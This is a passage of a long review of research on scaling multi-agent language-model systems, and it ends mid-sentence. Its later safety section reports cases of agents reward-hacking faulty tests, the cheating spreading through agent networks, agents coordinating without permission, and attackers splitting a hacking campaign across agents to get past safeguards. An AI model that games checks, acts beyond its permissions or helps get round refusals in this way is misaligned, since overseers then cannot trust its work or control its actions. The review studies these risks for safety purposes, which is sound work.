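Researchers can use programming contests to compare longer reasoning with more attempts, because tests show whether a program works. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model with 36 billion parameters to write a program, judge whether it was correct, and revise it if not. They could run this cycle up to 16 times in sequence, start up to 16 separate threads, or do both. The threads never communicated, and the system chose the program the model's own checks rated highest.

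A single attempt took about 60,000 tokens and solved 34 per cent of 456 hard problems. At 160,000 tokens, sequential revision solved about 49 per cent and separate attempts solved about 45 per cent. Revision is more efficient because the model can correct a specific mistake, whereas a new attempt may repeat it.

But revision stopped helping at around 500,000 tokens, with about 55 per cent of problems solved. With 16 threads of up to 16 rounds each, the system solved 61 per cent. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 127 times as many as a single attempt. After one thread stopped improving, others could still find a different approach.

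The model's ability to judge its own programs limited these gains. In a test with an earlier version of the model, at least one of eight separate attempts was correct on about 54 per cent of problems, but the system chose a correct program on only about 48 per cent. A perfect verifier would have closed this gap without any change in the model's ability to write programs.

### Many small teams

The results so far favour one agent, or agents working separately, over a team that communicates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for teams that communicate in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, 12 long tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and designing a stiff beam. Each agent usually worked for 12 hours, a scorer graded its solutions, and only the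 best solution counted. Team members could post results and read each other's on a shared forum, but they had no manager or assigned roles.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On average the teams scored 27 per cent higher, but much of that gain came from one task, a large, incomplete mathematical project in Lean. The best team filled in 55 per cent of the missing proofs, and the best separate agent 19 per cent. Without this task, the average gain falls to about 12 per cent. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers ran one.

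Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one sample, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In one task, agents wrote a program to classify the nodes of a network:

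| | Samples | Mean | Standard deviation | Predicted best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 100 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Teams of ten | 10 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

Working as a team raised the mean by 27 points, while having ten samples instead of a hundred lowered the score by about 17, so the teams scored higher. One team of 100 is a single sample and can't benefit from luck, so it would win only if its mean were much higher. For 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win. It fails mainly on tasks where many agents score zero or reach a ceiling.

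A single team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks in the same amount of time, so communication itself made a difference. Agents tagged their posts with words such as WIN and FAIL and copied good solutions quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying speeds up a small team but can lead a large one to converge on a single idea.

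The evidence about very large teams is thin. The researchers ran only one or two teams of 100 on each task. At that size, the forum's index listed only the newest and the unread posts, which could explain part of the decline. On the network task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score, so ten is not always the best size. The researchers matched agents and working hours, but not tokens.

Teamwork helped less when Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams won clearly on two tasks and by a shrinking margin on a third. Most of the other results were ties, and separate agents kept a lead of about one point on the Lean project.

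### Training a model for teamwork

Most of these studies used models that had not been trained to work in a team. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one to do so in *Avalon-M1*. Copies of their 120-billion-parameter model form an organisation in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board. After each task, every agent receives the same reward, based on what the organisation achieved rather than on its own contribution. Tasks have a deadline, so the agents benefit from dividing the work when that gets more done in time.

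The comparison includes both of the controls that most studies lack. One is a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the full organisation. The other is eight agents that never communicated, followed by a selector (the same model) that chose one of their answers. Zarov and colleagues ran all four versions on 14 benchmarks:

| | One agent | One agent, same tokens as the organisation | Eight separate agents | Organisation |
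|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

The organisation leads a single agent with the same number of tokens by less than half a point on average, and the two are practically equal on proofs. It looks clearly better when compared with an ordinary single agent. The organisation did best on professional tasks, where agents can divide the work and combine the parts. Separate agents did best at finding obscure facts, where one success in eight was often enough and the selector could recognise it.

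The organisation's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that, excluding delays from busy servers, it took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens. A proof took 48 minutes instead of 132. The organisation also took a little over half as long as the eight separate agents, because their run wasn't complete until the slowest one finished. But the test forced the single agent to use all its tokens, so it might have reached similar scores sooner if allowed to stop when it chose.

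Training for teamwork seems to affect whether a model performs better as a team than alone. Across 16 benchmarks, Avalon's model scored on average 3.6 points higher as an eight-specialist organisation than as a single agent. Two other models without this training scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower in the same organisation than as single agents. Zarov and colleagues caution that these two models may have done worse because they were unfamiliar with the software. Avalon's single agent may also have been at a disadvantage, because about 90 per cent of the tokens in its reinforcement learning came from multi-agent organisations.

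The training also changed how the organisations worked. Early on, every specialist reported to the chief executive. Later, in software projects, the chief executive more often hired a lead engineer, who built the first version and whom the other agents then consulted. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Nobody had prescribed these arrangements. It is not yet known how they would develop in organisations much larger than nine agents.

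### How large a team can grow

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, increased the number of agents from one to eight while keeping the model the same. The agents took turns in a discussion and each read everything said so far, so the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better in teams than alone. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall as agents were added.

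Longer discussions also contain more text to read, which could by itself cause the fall in accuracy, so Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 with four, then fell to 65 with eight. But they used only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the gap between four and eight agents is four answers out of 51. Other subjects showed a similar curve, but the results are weak evidence of exactly how many agents work best.

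Large teams score poorly on small token budgets because discussion among agents uses up tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of reasoning turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. By their formula, a team of ten would need about 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens per turn from a total of 4,800. They conclude that teams of more than three or four agents have too few tokens to reason adequately. This applies only when the total budget stays the same as agents join.

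Much larger groups can work if each agent reads messages from only a few others. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, connected more than a thousand agents in a network through which information flowed in one direction. This avoided the large amount of text that big discussions produce. As the number of agents grew, quality followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off.

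*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in three categories: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the results. Better models might fix some of these, but a vague assignment or a missing check is a fault in how people designed the system.

### Why the results differ

Differences in when a single agent stops improving explain much of the disagreement. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens improved the single agent by less than one point, debating teams by about three and ensembles by almost nine. Revision stopped improving Zhang's programs at about 500,000 tokens, after which separate threads raised the score further. On Wang's network task, an agent's second six hours added only 0.7 points to its average score. In each case, a small budget was better spent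 on more time for one agent, and adding agents became worthwhile after progress had slowed. This fits Ord's guess that groups become competitive on very long tasks, but the point at which progress slows varies greatly between tasks and models.

How a task turns effort into a result also matters. When only the best attempt counts and a scorer can recognise it, bad attempts do no harm and variety is valuable. When a team has to produce one report, a bad contribution can spoil it, so somebody has to check and combine the parts. This may explain why the evidence about managers conflicts. Kim's teams got their best results on financial analysis with an orchestrator, which combined several kinds of evidence. When Wang and colleagues had one agent assign work, the team did worse than both leaderless teams and separate agents on all three reported tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could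 share discoveries only through it.

Long searches also need reliable scoring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a system of eight agents that work in parallel on machine-learning competitions and share a pool of solutions. Earlier similar systems got worse when they searched for longer. The researchers traced much of the decline to noisy scoring, which let lucky or faulty solutions win. When they scored every solution in the same way and hid the correct answers from the agents, results kept improving from 24 to 72 hours.

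Useful diversity is harder to achieve than the theory of mixed groups might suggest. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing model families raised the effective size of debating teams, but a wider range of answers doesn't guarantee better ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of the strong model alone. Decentralised teams gained 2.0 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. Wang's small teams got their variety more easily, by running several groups separately.

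### Many small agents against a larger model

A developer also wants to know whether a group of cheaper models can replace a better one. Wang and colleagues compared their teams of Qwen3.8-27B with separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team of ten cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When the total price was the same, the teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. On the Lean project, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team. But eight teams cost the same as five agents, and the best team scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the five agents. Extra runs of GPT-5.6 Sol helped less because its scores varied little.

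80 agents on a small model can sometimes match or beat five on a much stronger one, at least when a scorer picks the winner. The prices are not quite comparable, since the researchers used the cost of graphics chips for Qwen and OpenAI's price per token for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol only as separate agents, and running it in teams might have restored its lead. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

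Zhang's 36-billion-parameter model also beat a stronger competitor, scoring 61 per cent against about 46 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Zhang and colleagues did not match the two systems' costs, and they had trained their model specifically on programming contests. Even a single thread that revised its own work scored higher than GPT-5, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of many agents.

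*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an attempt at Harvard to get more from limited models through a market. In this system, 10 to 17 agents bid for the chance to act and earn virtual money when their actions help. The system may remove agents that keep losing money. On mathematics problems, a group built on Llama 3.1 scored 15.9 per cent at first and 57 per cent after a series of practice problems, while one agent on the same model scored 51.9 per cent. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, so the rules probably contributed to the improvement. However, the group led the single agent by only about five points, and only after a good deal of practice.

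John reports that the team plans to compare three uses of the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model more computation for each problem, and running more agents. None of the studies here has made that full comparison. Some fix the model and vary how people use it, while others compare running costs but leave out the cost of training the larger model. The best choice could differ between a company that expects to solve a few hard problems and one that expects billions of requests, because the second can spread the training cost over far more use.

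## Large agent runs on real problems

Most controlled tests have used ten agents or fewer on benchmark tasks. Companies have run much larger groups on unsolved mathematics and on million-line software projects. Few researchers could afford runs this large, so the companies' results are the main evidence of what very large groups can do. These results are harder to interpret than controlled tests, because companies choose which ones to publish and rarely run a single agent for comparison.

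### How OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B the motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down under a smooth outside force.

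OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. It gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to guess the answer in advance.

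One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found a singularity that forms without any outside force. This surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to that version.

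The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

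The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. An agent that ran for the full 88 hours would have written about 41 tokens a second and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. These averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run and the totals may include smaller groups that worked on other versions of the problem.

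The agents on Navier–Stokes wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. Across all the problems, OpenAI counted 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages. Excluding Navier–Stokes, that comes to about 77,000 tokens per message. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent more messages for the amount they wrote, but it's unclear whether this helped them or just resulted from working in a larger group.

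Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In a post about OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price, though OpenAI's own costs for an internal model could be quite different.

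The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their research direction and whether their private Codex sessions had played a role. OpenAI denies looking at their work before they published it and points out that the proofs differ significantly. However, it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

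### What could explain the success

The new model is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI started the effort partly because the model's performance had suddenly improved. A large group magnifies such an improvement, because even a small rise in each attempt's chance of success can make at least one success likely. The model also improved during the run, so even the run's early and late stages are not directly comparable.

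The agents also had a large amount of inference compute. One agent writing at the average pace would take about a century to produce 130 billion tokens. A group of agents that never exchanged messages would have had the same compute and thousands of separate chances to find a useful idea.

Agents exchanged messages within their groups, and OpenAI's staff used Codex to carry ideas between groups. Both kinds of communication could have helped. The groups worked separately for a while before their ideas were pooled, which resembles the many small teams that did well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This may have preserved some variety that a single large discussion would have lost. But people decided when to pool the ideas, so this is weak evidence that 10,000 agents can organise themselves.

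People also chose the problems, moved the agents after the Euler result and gave them that result to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The rumours may also have helped by leading OpenAI to believe that an attempt was worth millions of dollars.

The proof checker's contribution to the search is less clear. Lean gives strong grounds for accepting the final proof, but OpenAI describes using it only after the agents had found their argument. If the agents didn't use it earlier, they had to judge for themselves which partial ideas were sound, and a group can do that badly when its members share blind spots.

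OpenAI has not published a run with a single agent, or one in which the agents worked without exchanging messages, so it is unknown how much of the success was due to coordination. The Euler result, which took about 5,000 agent-hours, suggests that a strong model doesn't always need a huge group. By comparison, 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000 agent-hours. But the two problems differ in difficulty, and OpenAI published no single-agent run on Euler either.

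### Major results with less reported teamwork

Other AI results from 2026 used far less compute, and some involved no reported teamwork. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2^n possible settings. The hypothesis was that the number of steps any method needs grows by at least some fixed factor with each added switch.

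Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such fixed factor exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, about the average for one Navier–Stokes agent. Anthropic does not state how many agents took part, but one agent working at the average Navier–Stokes pace could have written that many tokens in about four days.

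Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models wrote the Lean proof of the result and other copies reviewed it. Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, but it can't check that this theorem is the one in the paper. AI models made that comparison, so copies of one model could all have overlooked the same difference. A volunteer later read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers.

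OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower method than the one in its paper, but the slower method is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, the first version of the paper was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

On 6 October, OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results used, on average, as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful public service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used groups of 10,000 agents,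 because each agent would have had at most about 2,000 tokens.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents worked on each problem, so the proofs may have come from smaller groups. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go or in repeated cycles. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs.

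According to Leech and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's figures, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000 it tried. It solved special cases of another 27 per cent of the 372. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. If every attempt had used as much compute as the average success, all 4,000 would have taken 4 to 80 billion tokens, less than the Navier–Stokes run alone.

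Anthropic gives a fuller account of how agents divided the work on a result from August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the hypothesis is that all the important points where the function equals zero lie on one particular line. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

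The employee asked it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, agents that it started and gave tasks to. They proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent, but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Two subagents developed the main ideas and 13 others supplied ideas to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper.

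Half of the group therefore looked for new ideas without finding any, which is normal in a search because nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will work. The validators had a more distinct role. They looked for counterexamples and re-proved the result from scratch, and the group searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already published it.

The two sessions together used only 31 million output tokens. The subagents may not explain all of the difference between the sessions, because the second attempt was also more thorough and the employee repeatedly encouraged Claude. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its early doubts.

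On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. As an expert choosing promising directions, he may have done some of the work that OpenAI spread across many groups of agents. It is unclear how many agents Claude used for this proof.

| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Human role |
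|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes singularity | About 10,000 at once | 130 billion | Moved agents and pooled ideas |
| Euler singularity | Nearly 100 | Not disclosed | Chose the problem |
| Share of zeta zeros on the line | About 60 subagents | 31 million | Mostly encouragement |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | 14 million | None in finding the core method |
| OpenAI's 372 groups of results | Not disclosed | Roughly 1 to 20 million per result | Mostly a single prompt |
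| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | Unclear | Guided the approach |

The Navier–Stokes run used about 9,300 times as many output tokens as Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both results settled famous questions, so major discoveries don't always need thousands of agents. But the comparison can't show that the larger group was wasteful, because the problems may differ greatly in difficulty, the models were different, and the refutation's count of 14 million tokens may not include failed attempts.

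### Hundreds of agents writing software

Software is a harder test of coordination than a search for one proof, because its parts have to work together. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes what happened when Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, put hundreds of agents on single projects.

At first all the agents had equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three. By Amdahl's law, twenty agents would get that speed-up if 30 to 47 per cent of the work were serial.

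Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish, so the project could go a long time without real progress.

The system that worked separated planning from doing. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that combined changes and controlled their quality, but removed it because it slowed the other agents down.

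This may help explain the mixed evidence about managers in controlled tests. The manager in Wang and colleagues' experiments delayed its workers, whereas Cursor's planners created tasks in parallel and its workers could add their finished code directly. A hierarchy seems to help when it gives agents clear responsibilities and hurt when every result has to pass through one agent.

Cursor used the system to build a web browser from scratch. In about a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. But programmers who tried the published code in January 2026 found at first that it didn't compile. Later versions displayed recognisable pages, but with visible errors. On another project, the agents spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own software from one programming framework to another.

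The agents were also wasteful. Lin mentions trillions of tokens, while a million lines of code is only about ten million. The larger figure probably includes text the agents read, but very little of what they processed ended up in the finished program. Some agents ran for far too long, and Cursor still had to restart agents periodically to stop them drifting off task.

The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models at staying focused over long periods, and it planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming. Some of the improvement under Cursor's new organisation may therefore be due to better models. Lin also attributes a surprising amount of the system's behaviour to the wording of the prompts.

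The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex on an open-source project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, over four times the output of the Navier–Stokes run. The bill came to about $2 per million tokens, whereas GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million at the price Willison used. Most of Steinberger's tokens were probably text that the model read, which is much cheaper than text it writes, so token totals from different projects are often not comparable.

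### When every agent works on the same bug

Anthropic's C compiler project shows how a group of agents can stop benefiting from its size. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write one without a lead agent. Each copy claimed a task by creating a file in the shared project. The project cost about $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux, a large and widely used operating system.

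The agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could choose a different test. But compiling Linux was a single huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents had no advantage over one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. The test system used GCC for most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the bug had to be in that selection, so different agents could work on bugs in different files. Without changing the agents, Carlini had turned one large pass-or-fail test into many smaller ones. A good verifier for a group should therefore help agents find separate pieces of work as well as recognise a finished answer.

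The compiler still had serious limits. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. These faults are easier to miss than a failed proof, because a program can pass thousands of tests and still be slow or difficult to extend.

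### A research system with a single-agent comparison

In 2025, Anthropic described a multi-agent research system and compared it with a single agent. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned a search and gave parts of it to subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76.

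The group, however, typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that such systems work mainly because they let a model use enough tokens on a problem.

Separate context still helps with this kind of work. If the task is to find the board members of every large technology company, each subagent can research a few companies without filling its context with pages about the others. But early versions of the system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching for sources that didn't exist. The 90.2 per cent gain shows that the finished system was useful to people willing to pay for it, but not how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from extra tokens.

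### The comparisons that would reveal the cause

A single successful run is enough to show that a group of agents can solve a 90-year-old problem in four days, or that hundreds of agents can work together for weeks to build a large program. Explaining why the agents succeeded requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for small teams in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, holding prompts, tools and compute constant.

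An exact single-agent baseline for Navier–Stokes is impractical because one agent would need about a century to write as many tokens at the same pace. But OpenAI could run 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages, using the same model and the same Euler solution. It could also run the full group on an older model. Each test might cost millions of dollars, and the agents must not have access to the published proof or have learned it in training.

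Even then, one run of each kind would reveal little. Two systems that each succeed half the time would give different results in half of the comparisons by chance. A long list of unsolved problems, like the 4,000 that OpenAI used in October, would make a better test. OpenAI could give each problem to one agent, a group that communicates and a group that doesn't, allow each the same total number of tokens, and count how many problems each solves.

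## Risks from sudden abilities and from groups of agents

Developers usually judge whether a model is safe by testing it alone before they release it. But the next model may have a dangerous ability that the tested one lacked, and many copies of a model may do something together that one copy never did in the tests.

### When a test result goes out of date

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave an early version of the first argument. In outline:

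1. A dangerous ability can be absent from one model and present in the next.
2. Results from the earlier model don't reliably show that the ability is coming.
3. Therefore, safety tests on the earlier model don't show that the later one is safe.

Scaling laws make it less risky to invest in a larger model, because a company can predict that the model's loss will fall. But the company can't use them to predict what the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

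Some of the examples are weaker than the argument. In one, a Google model for writing programs doubled in size, and its success rate on a particular problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent. That is a useful gain, but the model still failed most of the time. The argument holds even without a true jump, because an ability that grows smoothly but quickly can go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

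The second premise is easier to challenge, because better measurement can give some warning. Developers can give partial credit on tests, test saved copies of a model during training, and fine-tune today's model to see whether an ability is close to emerging. Snell and colleagues' forecasts, which used fine-tuning, worked for models with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute, depending on the test. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, such forecasts would give three to eight months of warning. In that time, a developer could add safeguards it already knows how to build, but might struggle to invent new ones.

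Such warnings cover only abilities that somebody thought to test. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can test every use. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times out of 300, its success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A group of 10,000 agents with a good verifier could exploit a success rate of one in 10,000. To rule out that rate, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

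A developer can avoid part of the problem by testing the new model itself before release. But companies use models internally before release, sometimes while training continues, as OpenAI did in the Navier–Stokes run. An ability that appears late in training could be in use before anyone tests for it.

### Faults that a test of one agent can miss

The second argument concerns groups:

1. Developers mostly test agents one at a time.
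2. A group can have abilities or faults that none of its members shows alone.
3. Therefore, a group may be unsafe even if every member has passed its tests.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* supports the first premise. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of tests on groups of agents in developers' system cards, one of them a simulation of competing businesses. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second premise and concludes that developers can't assume a group of safe agents will be safe.

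The evidence on abilities is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the parts of the code that the separate agents covered, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so anyone who tested only separate agents would have learned little about which flaws the group could find.

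Dividing a task among agents can also defeat safeguards designed for one agent, because an agent can't refuse to take part in a plan that isn't visible from its own task. Anderson gives the example of a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had separate Claude agents do them.

The best evidence on faults comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and were forbidden to write code just to satisfy a test.

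Vaid's main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs and see whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

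*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, describes group failures that cannot be reduced to individual agents. Vaid's results don't fully support this claim. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to read. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A tester could therefore have found much of this fault by giving one agent the instructions and shared record it would have in a team.

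Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues (September 2026), looks at groups of agents doing research on their own. According to Vaid, some of those agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it spreading. A case study can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that whistleblowers need some power to act. Anderson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated without permission.

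Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a project the same name. In another, agents sharing a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests in a single run, and the system accepted 117. Anderson worries that something in a shared workplace, such as a company's code, could make many copies misbehave at once. A safety argument that shows only that a model has no hidden long-term goal would not address this risk.

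### Rare chain reactions in larger groups

To study what happens inside groups of agents as the groups grow, Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded over 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. The agents shared the same model, prompt and tools, and worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. The researchers traced each chain of responses, which they call a cascade, back to the statement that started it. They measured a cascade's size by counting how often agents delegated, revised, contradicted or combined statements.

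Most cascades were small and a few were enormous, with the largest at 1,320 events. The probability of a cascade of size x was roughly proportional to

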